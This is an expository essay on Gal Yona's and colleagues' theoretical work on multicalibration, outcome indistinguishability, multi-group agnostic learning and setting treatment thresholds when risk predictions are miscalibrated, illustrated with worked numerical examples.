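# Gal Yona's theoretical work on multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

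## Calibration for every group and outcome indistinguishability

Gal Yona is a computer scientist at Google Research in Tel Aviv who works on making large language models more factual and trustworthy. She wrote her doctorate on fairness in machine learning at the Weizmann Institute of Science, under Guy Rothblum. Three of her conference papers deal with what a predicted probability means and what one can do with it: *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learning* (2021), and *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2023). All three are about predictors, which are functions that give each individual a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability of some outcome.

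### The problem of individual probabilities

Suppose a hospital's program gives a patient a 30% chance of surviving five years. Five years later the patient is either alive or dead, and neither result shows whether 30% was right, because nobody can repeat those five years many times and count how often the patient survives.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider two ways of interpreting a predicted probability. One is to count people of the same type. If the program's input is only a patient's age and the shape of the tumour, many patients share a description, and 30% can mean that 30 in every 100 patients of that description survive. This works less well as the input becomes more detailed. If the input is a whole genome, almost every patient is the only one of their type, so the frequency within the type is 0 or 1. Even an input this detailed may lack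 the relevant information. A genome does not determine whether a person will repay a loan, for example.

The other way is to posit Nature, the papers' name for whatever process produces the real outcomes. Under Nature, each person has a true probability from which their outcome is drawn, and a prediction of 30% is right if that probability is 30%. But nobody observes these probabilities. With only one outcome per person, the data fit a world where outcomes are random and a fully determined world, where every true probability is 0 or 1, equally well. In 2015, the statistician Philip Dawid reviewed many philosophical accounts of individual risk, proposed a new one, and concluded that the notion remained elusive.

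The papers therefore specify what evidence could show a prediction of 30% to be wrong, rather than what makes it true, and require predictions to withstand that evidence.

### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The oldest check of this kind is calibration, which requires that among all individuals with the prediction v, a fraction v have the outcome, up to a small tolerance α. It is a weak check because errors on different groups can cancel out. If a program gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of survival and 30 survive, it is perfectly calibrated. But the patients might fall into two groups, with 12 of 60 surviving in group A (a rate of 0.2) and 18 of 40 in group B (a rate of 0.45). The prediction is then 0.1 too high for A and 0.15 too low for B. A doctor who rations a treatment by predicted survival will give group B too little of it, even though the program is calibrated.

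Multiaccuracy rules this out by requiring that, in every group of a chosen collection, the average prediction be within α of the average outcome. If the collection contains A and B, the program's average prediction has to change to about 0.2 for A and 0.45 for B.

But averages can hide errors too. Suppose the program tosses coins in group B, giving 0.7 to twenty patients and 0.2 to the other twenty, and suppose nine patients in each twenty survive. The average prediction in B is 0.45, exactly as it should be, and multiaccuracy holds. Yet of the patients at 0.7 only 45% survive. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced, catches this. It requires calibration within every group of the collection, including groups that overlap. (The formal definition skips prediction values that very few members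 of a group receive, since no one could check them from limited data. At most a fraction α of any group escapes in this way.)

The choice of groups matters, and a few large ones are not enough. A lender could assign every member of a poor community that community's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated on the community, but members who would have repaid in full would still be denied loans. At the other extreme, being right about every subset of people amounts to being right about each person, which no one can learn to do from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use the groups that a limited class of computations can identify from the data, such as all combinations of four attributes or all decision trees up to a certain depth. These groups need not have anything to do with race or sex.

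They defend the choice with an example about weather. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days a 0.8 chance of rain in one city and a 0.2 chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that its two dry days were given a 0.8 chance of rain even though they were just as dry as dry days elsewhere. But nobody could have told those two days from the others beforehand. A group has grounds for complaint if it could have been identified in advance from the data, but not if it can be identified only in hindsight.

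A multicalibrated predictor also need not be very complex. The complexity of a computation can be measured by the size of a circuit that performs it, meaning its number of logic gates. If circuits of size s can decide who belongs to each group, and each group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, then a multicalibrated predictor of size O(s/α⁴γ) exists, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The bound holds however complicated Nature is. Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to make any existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its mean squared distance from the true probabilities.

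### Outcome indistinguishability

Each of these notions covers one kind of statistic. Dwork and colleagues wanted a standard that covers every check an observer has the computing power to run. They took the idea from cryptography, where a generator of random-looking bits is good enough if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from real randomness. A predictor can also be used to generate data, by taking a real patient and randomly drawing an outcome that is 1 with the predicted probability. If the predictor is good, these records should look like real ones.

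To make this exact, let i be an individual drawn at random from the population, o the real outcome, and õ an outcome drawn from the prediction p(i). A distinguisher A takes an individual and an outcome, has some degree of access to the predictor p, and outputs 1 ("accepts") or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of distinguishers, with margin ε, if for every A in the class

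−ε ≤ Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1] ≤ ε.

Accepting is not a mark of approval here. All that matters is whether A accepts real and modelled outcomes equally often.

For the earlier program that gives all 100 patients 0.3, the distinguisher "in B and outcome 1" accepts real outcomes with probability 0.18, since 18 of the 100 patients are survivors in B. It accepts modelled outcomes with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by B's share of the population, 0.4, gives 0.15, which is the program's error on B.

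For any group, dividing the gap by the group's share of the population gives the error. This is why OI and multiaccuracy match when distinguishers receive only the individual and the outcome. If every distinguisher of the form "in S and outcome 1" has a small gap, every group S has a small error, but small groups need a tighter margin. If B made up only 1% of the population, the same error of 0.15 would produce a gap of 0.0015, which is within a margin of 0.01. To keep the error in every group below α, the margin has to be α times the share of the smallest group.

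The converse also holds. Any deterministic distinguisher of this kind is determined by two groups, the people it accepts when the outcome is 1 and the people it accepts when the outcome is 0. Its gap is at most the sum of the predictor's errors on those two groups, so multiaccuracy to within ε/2 on all such groups gives OI with margin ε.

In the next version of OI, the distinguisher also sees the prediction. The test "in B and outcome 1" is useless against the coin-tossing program, because it accepts real outcomes with probability 0.18 and modelled ones with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.18. But the test "in B, prediction 0.7 and outcome 1" accepts real outcomes with probability 0.09 and modelled ones with probability 0.14. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by the 0.2 of the population who are in B and have that prediction gives 0.25, the difference between the predicted 0.7 and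 the actual rate of 0.45. With access to predictions, then, OI matches multicalibration, though the margin has to shrink faster than before. If predictions take m possible values and the smallest group has share γ, multicalibration to within α requires a margin of α²γ/m. With ten values, γ = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.0004.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues picture a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or generated from the program's predictions, and it should be unable to tell which. The four levels of OI differ in what else the board can use. In the table, s is the size of the distinguishers, q is the number of queries each may make, and d is the number of bits in a patient's description.

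| Level | What the board has besides the files | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | The prediction for each patient in the files | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | The program's answer for any patient it cares to enter | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The program's full code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated Nature is, but they jump at the third level because of how the predictor is trained. The training procedure, described in the next section, starts from a constant guess and corrects it at most O(1/ε²) times, each time using a distinguisher that has found a gap. At the first two levels, each correction adds a couple of copies of that distinguisher to the predictor. At the third level, the distinguisher makes q queries, and each query needs its own copy of the current predictor, so each correction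 multiplies the size by roughly 2q. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the size is 100 times s at the first two levels and q¹⁰⁰ times s at the third.

The double-exponential figure for code access assumes distinguishers whose size can grow polynomially with the length of the code they read. Each correction then raises the predictor's size to a power, and repeating this many times produces the double-exponential growth. If the distinguishers grow much more slowly than the code, a predictor of size polynomial in 1/ε is enough.

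In comments on *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Oded Goldreich identifies these upper levels, where the distinguisher has access to the predictor, as the novel part. Without that access, OI is a special case of the indistinguishability that cryptographers already use. The upper levels extend that notion because they give the distinguisher information about one of the two things being compared.

### Why query access is expensive

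Dwork and colleagues prove that no construction can produce predictors of modest size at the third level if either of two assumptions about computation holds.

The first assumption is that counting the cliques of k points in a network of n points takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k, even for randomised algorithms. A clique is a set of points that are all linked to each other. The proof builds an artificial population in which each individual is a network paired with a clique size, and the outcome is one bit computed from the number of cliques of that size in the network.

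A distinguisher has to check such an outcome with little computation of its own, so it relies on queries to the predictor. A clique of size j that contains the point v consists of v and a clique of size j − 1 among v's neighbours. The distinguisher can therefore query the predictor about the smaller cliques in each neighbourhood, add up the counts and divide by j. In a network of four points with every link present, each point has three links among its neighbours, and 4 × 3 / 3 gives the correct count of four triangles. (Since the predictor supplies single bits and may be wrong on some networks, the distinguisher needs extra queries to reassemble the counts and correct the errors.) A predictor that passes at size 3 has to be right about most triangle counts, so the distinguisher at size 4 can rely on its answers, and the same argument applies at each larger size. At the largest size, the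 predictor has to do the whole count, which takes a lot of computation.

In terms of the margin ε, any predictor that passes must have size at least d^Ω(1/ε), where Ω(·) is the counterpart of O(·) for lower bounds. The construction in the table has size d^O(1/ε²) for distinguishers of fixed polynomial size. This leaves a gap between the bounds, with exponents on the order of 100 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Still, the lower bound rules out predictors whose size is a fixed polynomial in s and 1/ε, like those at the first two levels.

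The second assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, is that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one. Dwork and colleagues consider this the milder assumption, but it gives a weaker result. It yields a population for which no polynomial-time predictor passes, but Nature is too complex to simulate efficiently, and the margin has to shrink as descriptions get longer.

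The clique assumption is the stronger of the two, but other conjectures in complexity theory support it. An algorithm that found cliques of k points in time n to a power growing more slowly than k would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that satisfiability, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. An equally fast algorithm for counting cliques would refute the matching conjecture about counting solutions. Both lower bounds are still conditional. If someone found a fast way to count cliques, the first bound would no longer be proved, but that would not show that a small predictor exists for the third level.

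### Should auditors be able to query the program?

Dwork and colleagues draw a political conclusion from the gap between the second and third levels. If courts are to rely on risk scores, as they often do in the United States, auditors should at the very least be able to query the algorithm. A file of its past predictions is not enough, because an auditor with a fixed computing budget can run significantly stronger tests with queries.

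The premise is sound if the complexity assumptions are, but its scope is limited. Auditors can detect the failures they usually look for without querying the program. The files alone are enough to show that the program shortchanges group B, and anyone with the files and the predictions can detect the coin-tossing program. Queries add power only where predictions about other people help to check the outcome of the person in question. The clique population was designed to have that structure. Whether reoffending or survival has it is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

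Auditors also want to test how a program responds to different inputs, for example by entering the same defendant twice with different postcodes to see whether the score changes. The result is worth knowing, but a distinguisher that uses only the program's behaviour and ignores the outcome accepts real and modelled outcomes equally often, so it never finds a gap. This sort of access therefore needs a justification other than OI.

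Dwork and colleagues prove that queries made before the auditor sees the case add nothing essential, because any short summary they produce could have been built into an ordinary test that uses only files and predictions. A regulator who spends one afternoon running a fixed list of queries on the program and leaves with a summary therefore doesn't gain the power that the theorem describes. The auditor needs continued access to the program while working through individual cases.

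The theorem also creates a problem for the auditor, because it shows that for some populations no efficient predictor passes every efficient test that can query it. Failing such an audit would then not prove carelessness, since every competitor's program would fail it as well. Query access may still be a good idea, but the case for giving it to auditors rests partly on ordinary considerations about transparency, and the mathematics supports it less than the paper suggests.

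### A predictor that passes and is wrong about everyone

A predictor can pass an audit even when its predictions are far from the true probabilities. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, and no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at which half a given patient belongs to. A predictor that gives every patient a probability of 1/2 is off by 1/2 each time, but it still passes, because no one with realistic computing power would notice if coin tosses replaced the real outcomes.

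Dwork and colleagues describe this prediction as the best computationally feasible understanding of Nature. They also warn that their positive results amount to a way of learning an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot expose. Both descriptions are fair, because 1/2 is the best prediction a doctor can make from the records, but it is not a fact about the patient's own body.

Dwork and colleagues show that efficient predictors cannot always meet a stronger requirement, that the predictions themselves be indistinguishable from Nature's true probabilities. One distinguisher rejects with probability equal to the distance between the prediction and the real outcome. In the case of the two halves, it never rejects Nature's own probabilities, which are all 0 or 1 and always correct, but it rejects the prediction 1/2 half the time. Passing even this one simple test therefore requires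 predictions close to the truth, which no efficient predictor can produce in this case. Nobody could run the test anyway, since it needs samples of the true probabilities.

The wrong predictor passes because the distinguishers are limited. With unlimited computing power, they could check every subset of patients, including the subset who survive, so even the first level of OI would force predictions close to the truth. The available data also limit them. If a new scan separates the two halves, distinguishers that use the scan will detect the gap, and the prediction of 1/2 will no longer pass. The developer can then resume training from the old predictor, with the scan as an additional input.

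## Training one predictor that serves every group

### The training loop

A distinguisher that finds a gap also shows which way the predictions are wrong. Dwork and colleagues use this to train a predictor that satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI). The procedure starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and then repeats these steps:

1. For each distinguisher A in the class, estimate the gap Δ, its acceptance rate on real outcomes minus its rate on modelled ones.
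2. If every gap lies within the margin ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a distinguisher whose gap is too large. For each individual i, let c(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0). This is 1 if A accepts i only with outcome 1, −1 if A accepts i only with outcome 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference.
4. Add Δ · c(i) to each prediction (the original procedure adds half as much), move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end, and return to step 1.

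The earlier program gives all 100 patients a prediction of 0.3, but the true rates are 0.2 for the 60 in group A and 0.45 for the 40 in group B. The test "in B and outcome 1" has a gap of 0.06, and its c(i) is 1 inside B and 0 outside it, so the update raises B's predictions from 0.30 to 0.36. The matching test for group A has a gap of −0.06, so its update lowers A's predictions to 0.24. If these are the only two tests and the margin is 0.01, the loop stops after four updates for B and two for A, with predictions of about 0.43 for B and 0.22 for A.

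To show that the loop always stops, the proof tracks the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. Nobody can compute this distance, but the procedure never needs it. In the example, measured to the true group rates, it starts at 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. Raising B to 0.36 cuts it by 0.00576. (The original half-step, to 0.33, cuts it by 0.00324.)

The same holds in general. Let p\*(i) be the true probability for individual i. A accepts i's real outcome more often than the modelled one by exactly (p\*(i) − p(i)) · c(i), and this difference averages Δ over the population. Adding Δ · c(i) to the predictions therefore lowers their mean squared distance from the true probabilities by 2Δ² minus Δ² times the average of c(i)². Since c(i)² is at most 1, the distance falls by at least Δ², which is more than ε². Moving predictions back into the range from 0 to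 1 only brings them closer to the true probabilities. If the initial predictor assigns 1/2 to everyone, the distance starts at no more than 1/4. It cannot go below zero, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) updates.

When distinguishers can query the predictor, Dwork and colleagues use the current predictor to answer the queries during training, since the final one does not exist yet. The argument that training stops still holds, because it does not depend on how the distinguisher computes its output. But the predictor grows quickly, because each round builds copies of the last predictor into the next one. If distinguishers have size s and make q queries, a predictor of size S grows to at most 3s + (2q + 1)S in one round. With ten queries and a starting size of s, the bound is 24s after one round, 507s after two and 10,650s after three. If distinguishers receive only the predictions for the cases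 they are given, each round adds at most 3s, so the bound after three rounds is 10s.

### Competing with the best rule in every group

Most machine learning starts from a loss rather than from tests. A loss is a number that measures how bad a set of predictions is, and the learner looks for a predictor that makes it small. In agnostic learning, the learner has a benchmark class of rules and must find a predictor whose loss on the whole population is within ε of the best rule's. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume any of the rules is good.

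Agnostic learning can fail a small group. Suppose a high value of some blood marker means survival for the 950 patients in group T and death for the 50 patients in group S, and the benchmark contains the rule "high means survival" and its opposite. An agnostic learner can choose the first rule because it is wrong about only 5% of patients, even though it is wrong about every patient in S.

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, require good performance in every group at once. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Given a benchmark class H and a collection G of groups, which may overlap, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor p such that

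L_g(p) ≤ min L_g(h) + ε, with the minimum over all rules h in H,

for every group g in G that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. L_g is the loss within g. The amount of training data may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/γ and the logarithms of the sizes of H and G.

In the blood marker example, neither rule meets this standard, since each is wrong about everyone in one of the groups. The learner has to go outside the benchmark class and use one rule in S and the other in T. This is easy when groups are disjoint, but when they overlap, anyone who belongs to both gets only one prediction, and the right prediction for one group may be wrong for the other.

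The requirement compares each group's loss only with the best the benchmark can achieve for that group. It does not require equal losses across groups, because, as Rothblum and Yona point out, a learner can equalize losses by deliberately making worse predictions for some groups.

### When no predictor can serve both groups

For some losses the goal is impossible. Rothblum and Yona give an example with a loss that penalizes both wrong predictions and treating similar people differently. Suppose that of 100 loan applicants, 80 belong only to group S, 10 only to group T, and 10 to both, and that applicants within each of these three sets have identical files. The 80 will default and the other 20 will repay. The lender's similarity measure counts the 80 and the 10 in both groups as alike. A group's loss is the average of its share of wrong predictions and the chance that two randomly drawn members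 count as alike but get different predictions. The benchmark has two rules, "everyone repays" and "everyone defaults".

In T, "everyone repays" has a loss of 0. In S, "everyone defaults" is wrong about 10 people in 90 and has a loss of 0.056. The conflict is over the ten people in both groups:

- If the predictor has them defaulting, at least half of T gets a wrong prediction, and T's loss is at least 0.25.
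- If it has them repaying, S's loss is at least 0.099, because two random members of S are then an alike pair with different predictions about 20% of the time. Predicting repayment for the 80 as well would remove the difference but raise the loss to 0.44.

No predictor comes within 0.04 of the benchmark in both groups. (Rothblum and Yona give similarity much more weight than accuracy, but equal weights are enough.)

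Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris had already found an impossible case in 2019, using the average of the false positive and false negative rates. But no fixed sample size is enough to estimate that loss. If one person in a million has outcome 0, the rule "predict 1 for everyone" has a false positive rate of 100%, but a sample that misses this person contains no false positives. The loan example shows that the conflict can arise even when the loss is easy to estimate.

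### Which losses are safe

Rothblum and Yona's main theorem identifies the losses for which the goal is always achievable. It uses three properties.

A loss is unambiguous if, for a population of one person with a known outcome probability, exactly one prediction minimises it. Squared error is unambiguous because for a person with probability 0.3, the best prediction is 0.3. The share of wrong predictions is also unambiguous, except for a tie when the probability is exactly 1/2. The similarity loss on its own is ambiguous, because one person is always treated like themselves, so every prediction is equally good.

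A loss is compatible if, for every population, benchmark class, collection of groups and ε above zero, some predictor meets the multi-group goal. The definition does not require that this predictor can be learned from data.

A loss is f-proper if some fixed function f turns a person's features and outcome probability into the best prediction for that person in every population. For squared error, f returns the probability unchanged, and for the share of wrong predictions, f rounds it to 0 or 1. The mixed loss in the loan example has no such function, because the best prediction for the ten people who belong to both groups is "default" when the loss is computed over S and "repay" when it is computed over T.

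If a loss is f-proper, it is compatible, because applying f to everyone's true probability is optimal in all groups at once. The harder direction is that every unambiguous, compatible loss is f-proper. The proof defines f(x, z) as the unique best prediction for a population that consists only of person x, with outcome probability z. Suppose that in some larger population, applying f to everyone is not optimal, and another predictor h′ has a lower loss. Now let the collection of groups contain every single individual and also the whole population, and let the benchmark contain both predictors. Each one-person group insists on f's prediction for its member. If all of them get it, the whole population has a higher loss than under h′. No predictor satisfies every group, so the loss was not compatible after all. (The argument treats nearly optimal predictions as if they were optimal. That is harmless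 for losses that change gradually with the predictions, but contrived losses that jump can break it.)

Blum and Lykouris had shown that the goal is achievable for decomposable losses, which average a separate loss for each person. It is also achievable for calibration error, which is not decomposable because whether a prediction of 0.3 is calibrated depends on everyone else who gets 0.3. Calibration error is still f-proper, because the true probabilities are calibrated in every population.

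### From passing tests to low loss

The second half of the theorem is that an f-proper loss is also learnable if a moderate sample is enough to estimate the loss of every rule in a finite class. Rothblum and Yona prove this by reducing the problem to one about outcome indistinguishability.

They build one test for each pair of a group g and a benchmark rule h. The test takes a batch of people with their outcomes and predictions, keeps those in g, and applies f to their predictions. It accepts if the resulting loss is at most slightly above h's loss on the same people. When the outcomes are drawn from the predictor itself, its predictions are the true probabilities, so f gives the best possible answers and the test almost always accepts. If the predictor satisfies OI, the test must accept almost as often on real outcomes, which can happen only if the transformed predictions compete with h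 in g. A predictor that passes the tests for all pairs therefore competes with every benchmark rule in every group after f is applied.

The program that gives everyone 0.3 fails such a test. Suppose the test uses squared error to compare the program with the rule "predict 0.45" on group B. On outcomes drawn from the program's own predictions, 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21 and 0.45 has 0.2325, so the test accepts. On real outcomes, where 45% of B survive, 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.27 and 0.45 has 0.2475, so with a slack of 0.01 and a large enough batch, the test nearly always rejects. The training loop can then adjust the program to reduce the difference between the test's results on the two sets of outcomes.

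The tests here depend on one loss, but an omnipredictor is a single predictor that people can train once and then adapt to many losses. Rothblum explains in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration on suitable groups produces an omnipredictor, and that the same follows for outcome indistinguishability (OI) because the two notions are equivalent.

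### The cost in data and computing time

The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. With 1,000 groups and a million rules there are a billion tests, and the natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7. Doubling the number of groups raises the logarithm to 21.4, an increase of about 3%. A developer can therefore add many groups with little extra data, as long as the groups are not too small. The requirement also grows with 1/γ, because a batch has to contain enough members of the smallest group.

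Published figures differ on how the method's requirement depends on accuracy. Rothblum and Yona's manuscript states a bound that works out to about 1/ε² for standard losses, while Tosh and Hsu's *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) puts the requirement at about 1/ε⁸. At ε = 0.1, the two figures differ by a factor of a million. Both also include a factor of 1/δ⁴, which is 160,000 for a 5% chance of failure.

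Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data, because the simplest version of the loop checks all billion tests in every round. There is probably no good shortcut for arbitrary groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a group on which a predictor fails is as hard as agnostic learning, which is known to be difficult. They also showed the converse, so the search is fast when the groups have enough structure to make agnostic learning easy.

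### Who chooses the groups and the rules

The guarantee is only as strong as the choice of groups and benchmark. Rothblum and Yona describe how someone who wants to discriminate could exploit this. They could delete the features that define a group, so that it never appears in the collection, or keep the group and fill the benchmark with rules that work badly for it. If every rule in the benchmark is wrong about 40% of the group's members, a predictor that is also wrong about 40% of them still meets the guarantee.

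This can also happen without bad intent. Rothblum notes that a set of features may be informative about the general population but leave out what matters for a minority. Even the best rule for the minority is then poor, so a predictor can match it and still serve the minority badly. Rothblum and Yona conclude that people should scrutinise the groups and the benchmark separately from the guarantee. In practice, that scrutiny may matter more than the choice of ε, because more training data cannot fix a bad benchmark.

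### Faster and simpler learners

Some later learners for decomposable losses need neither OI nor calibration. Tosh and Hsu's simpler method produces a decision list, a series of lines like "if the person is in group g, use rule h", in which the first matching line applies. The learner looks for a group and a rule that does clearly better on that group than the current list, puts the pair at the top, and repeats. Each new line changes predictions only inside its group and improves them there, so the loss on the whole population falls each time and the process must end. The list is easy to read, but the method needs about 1/ε³ examples.

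Their second method needs less data. It builds on Blum and Lykouris, who studied predictions made one after another and used "sleeping experts", which make predictions only on some rounds. Here each pair of a group and a rule is an expert that is active only when a member of the group arrives. The excess loss in a group with n training examples is at most about √(log(|G||H|)/n), ignoring constants. With 10,000 examples from the group and the billion pairs above, this bound is 0.046. It would be 0.037 for a learner who knew in advance that only this group mattered, so serving the other 999 groups as well adds less than 0.01. The drawbacks are that the predictor is randomised and the algorithm has to keep track of every pair.

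If every group has a rule that is never wrong about its members, the error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that this rate can be reached by choosing the best fit from a larger class of predictors, each of which agrees with some benchmark rule on each group. Finding the best fit is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

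Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, largely settles how much data multi-group learning needs. The result covers infinite classes of groups and rules, as long as they have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can divide in every possible way. If the groups have dimension d_G and the rules d_H, about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples are enough. Under mild conditions on the classes, no learner can succeed with substantially fewer, however much computing power it has. In this bound, ε limits a group's excess loss multiplied by its share of the population, so small groups need more data. The algorithm avoids listing every pair of a group and a rule by making polynomially many calls to a subroutine that finds the best pair on weighted data.

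That subroutine can itself be computationally hard. Okoroafor constructs groups and rules that are each easy to search separately, but for which finding the best pair is NP-hard. Whether an efficient learner can avoid this joint search in general is still open. It can when each person belongs to at most k groups and a program can list them. The learner then needs only a subroutine that finds the best rule, which it calls at most 2k/ε times. For example, if each group consists of people who agree on some subset of ten attributes, k is 1,024, and the learner makes at most about 41,000 calls when ε = 0.05.

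For an ordinary loss such as the share of wrong predictions, these newer methods are a better choice than Rothblum and Yona's reduction to OI. The reduction still covers losses that they do not, including calibration error.

### Outcomes beyond yes and no

So far every outcome has been 0 or 1, so a single number describes its whole distribution. Describing the distribution of a patient's survival time in years usually takes more than one number. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends OI to outcomes with many possible values or a continuous range. It gives several definitions, because a predictor may specify the full distribution for each person or only some statistics of it, such as its moments (the averages of the outcome, its square and so on).

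Suppose one model has every patient living exactly five years, and another has half of them dying at once and half living ten years. Both have a mean of five years, so a test that uses only mean survival time cannot tell them apart. A test that uses the average squared survival time can, because that average is 25 in the first model and 50 in the second. Dwork, Kim and colleagues provide learning algorithms for these versions of OI and find that OI still corresponds to a form of multicalibration, though the connection is subtler than for yes/no outcomes.

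*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes this efficient when cases arrive one at a time. In each round, the algorithm receives the features of a person or a day, outputs a distribution over outcomes, and then receives the real outcome. The data need not come from a fixed population, and an adversary may even choose them. Earlier methods either handled only yes/no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one. The new algorithm handles certain infinite classes of tests, including all polynomials up to a given degree, in nearly linear total time.

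The algorithm keeps a running total of its past errors on the tests. In each round it picks a forecast, at random if necessary, whose expected error does not point in the same direction as that total, whatever the outcome. The squared length of the total then grows each round by at most about the squared length of one error. If each error has length at most 1, the total after 10,000 rounds has length at most about 100, so the average error is at most about 0.01. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

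One of Farina and Perdomo's examples is daily rainfall in all 50 US states. The forecasts have to capture both each state's average and how the states vary together, since a storm that hits Massachusetts will probably hit Rhode Island too. Another example is predicting the next token in a text, where the tests are linear functions of a fixed numerical representation of the preceding text. The guarantee is weaker for tests whose output changes more when their input changes slightly. It also covers only tests limited to forecasts for the cases that actually arise, so it does not remove the added difficulty of query access.

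## Setting decision thresholds when predictions are miscalibrated

Whether a doctor should treat a patient with a predicted risk of 0.04 depends on how much the treatment helps someone who needs it and how much it harms someone who doesn't. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) ask how to make such decisions when the predictions may be somewhat wrong.

### The therapeutic threshold

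Let P be the gain from treating someone with a disease, and L the loss from treating someone without it. If a patient's true risk is r, treatment is worth rP − (1 − r)L on average. This is zero when

r = L / (P + L),

and that risk is the therapeutic threshold. Above it, treating does more good than harm. A threshold of 0.05 means that P is 19 times L, so one correct treatment makes up for 19 needless ones.

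Rothblum and Yona cite a set of published scores for colorectal cancer: −100 for missing a cancer, −11 for catching one early, −1 for exposing a healthy person to the risk of bleeding or a perforated colon, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. P is then 89 and L is 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011.

Net benefit adds up these gains and losses over a population. It is P times the fraction of patients who get a correct treatment, minus L times the fraction who get a needless one. Only the ratio of P to L matters, so Rothblum and Yona set the smaller of the two to 1.

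If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, using the therapeutic threshold as the cut-off maximizes net benefit. Among patients with prediction v, a fraction v have the disease, so treating them does more good than harm on average exactly when v is above the threshold.

### What miscalibration can do

Suppose predictions come in steps of 0.01, and a program gives every patient a risk of 1 when the true risk is 0.95, an error of only 0.05. If the treatment is dangerous and the therapeutic threshold is 0.99, P is 1 and L is 99. The doctor, following the predictions, treats everyone, for a net benefit of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 per patient, compared with 0 for treating nobody.

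A predictor is clinically harmful if a doctor would do better without it, by treating everyone or treating no one. The harm is the difference in net benefit, which is 4 here. Finer steps could make it larger, because they allow thresholds closer to 1 and so larger values of L. With steps of 0.1, the highest threshold below 1 is 0.9, L is 9, and treating everyone yields 0.5. The example also shows a limit on omnipredictors, which are single predictors that people can adapt to many losses. Even a small calibration error can do great harm when the loss penalizes one kind of mistake much more than the other.

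Harm of this kind occurs in practice. Rothblum and Yona cite Collins and Altman's study of British patients, in which the Framingham score overestimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. At thresholds of around 20% and higher, using the score was worse than not using it.

### The threshold with the smallest worst-case regret

The regret of a threshold is the net benefit of the best threshold in hindsight minus the net benefit of the one the doctor used. Regret is at least as large as the clinical harm, because treating everyone and treating no one correspond to thresholds of 0 and 1.

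Nobody can compute the regret in advance, because it depends on the true risks. Rothblum and Yona assume that the doctor knows only an upper limit α on the calibration error. For each possible threshold, they find the largest regret that any predictor within this limit could cause in any population. They then choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret.

The result depends on the measure of calibration error. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between a prediction and the observed frequency among people who receive it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many people receive each prediction. If predictions match the observed frequencies for 90% of patients and are off by 0.3 for the rest, the MCE is 0.3 and the ECE is 0.03.

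For a therapeutic threshold t, the solutions are:

| Therapeutic threshold | Threshold to use if MCE is at most α | Threshold to use if ECE is at most α |
|---|---|---|
| t below α | 2t − α, or 0 if that is negative | 1 + α − α/t, or 0 if that is negative |
| t from α to 1 − α | t | t |
| t above 1 − α | 2t − (1 − α), or 1 if that is larger than 1 | αt/(1 − t), or 1 if that is larger than 1 |

With α = 0.1, a therapeutic threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while a threshold of 0.095 becomes 0.09 under maximum error and about 0.047 under expected error. The patient with a predicted risk of 0.04 and a therapeutic threshold of 0.05 should get the treatment if the maximum error could be more than 0.06, or the expected error more than about 0.051.

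### Why the threshold moves only near the ends

With a decision threshold of 0.095 and a maximum error of 0.1, patients predicted just below the threshold go untreated, but their true risk could be as high as 0.195, which is 0.1 above the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. Patients predicted just above the threshold are treated, but their true risk could be as much as 0.095 below that point, because risk cannot be negative. Regret is proportional to these distances, so the worst-case regret is larger for leaving patients untreated. Lowering the decision threshold to 0.09 makes both maximum distances 0.095.

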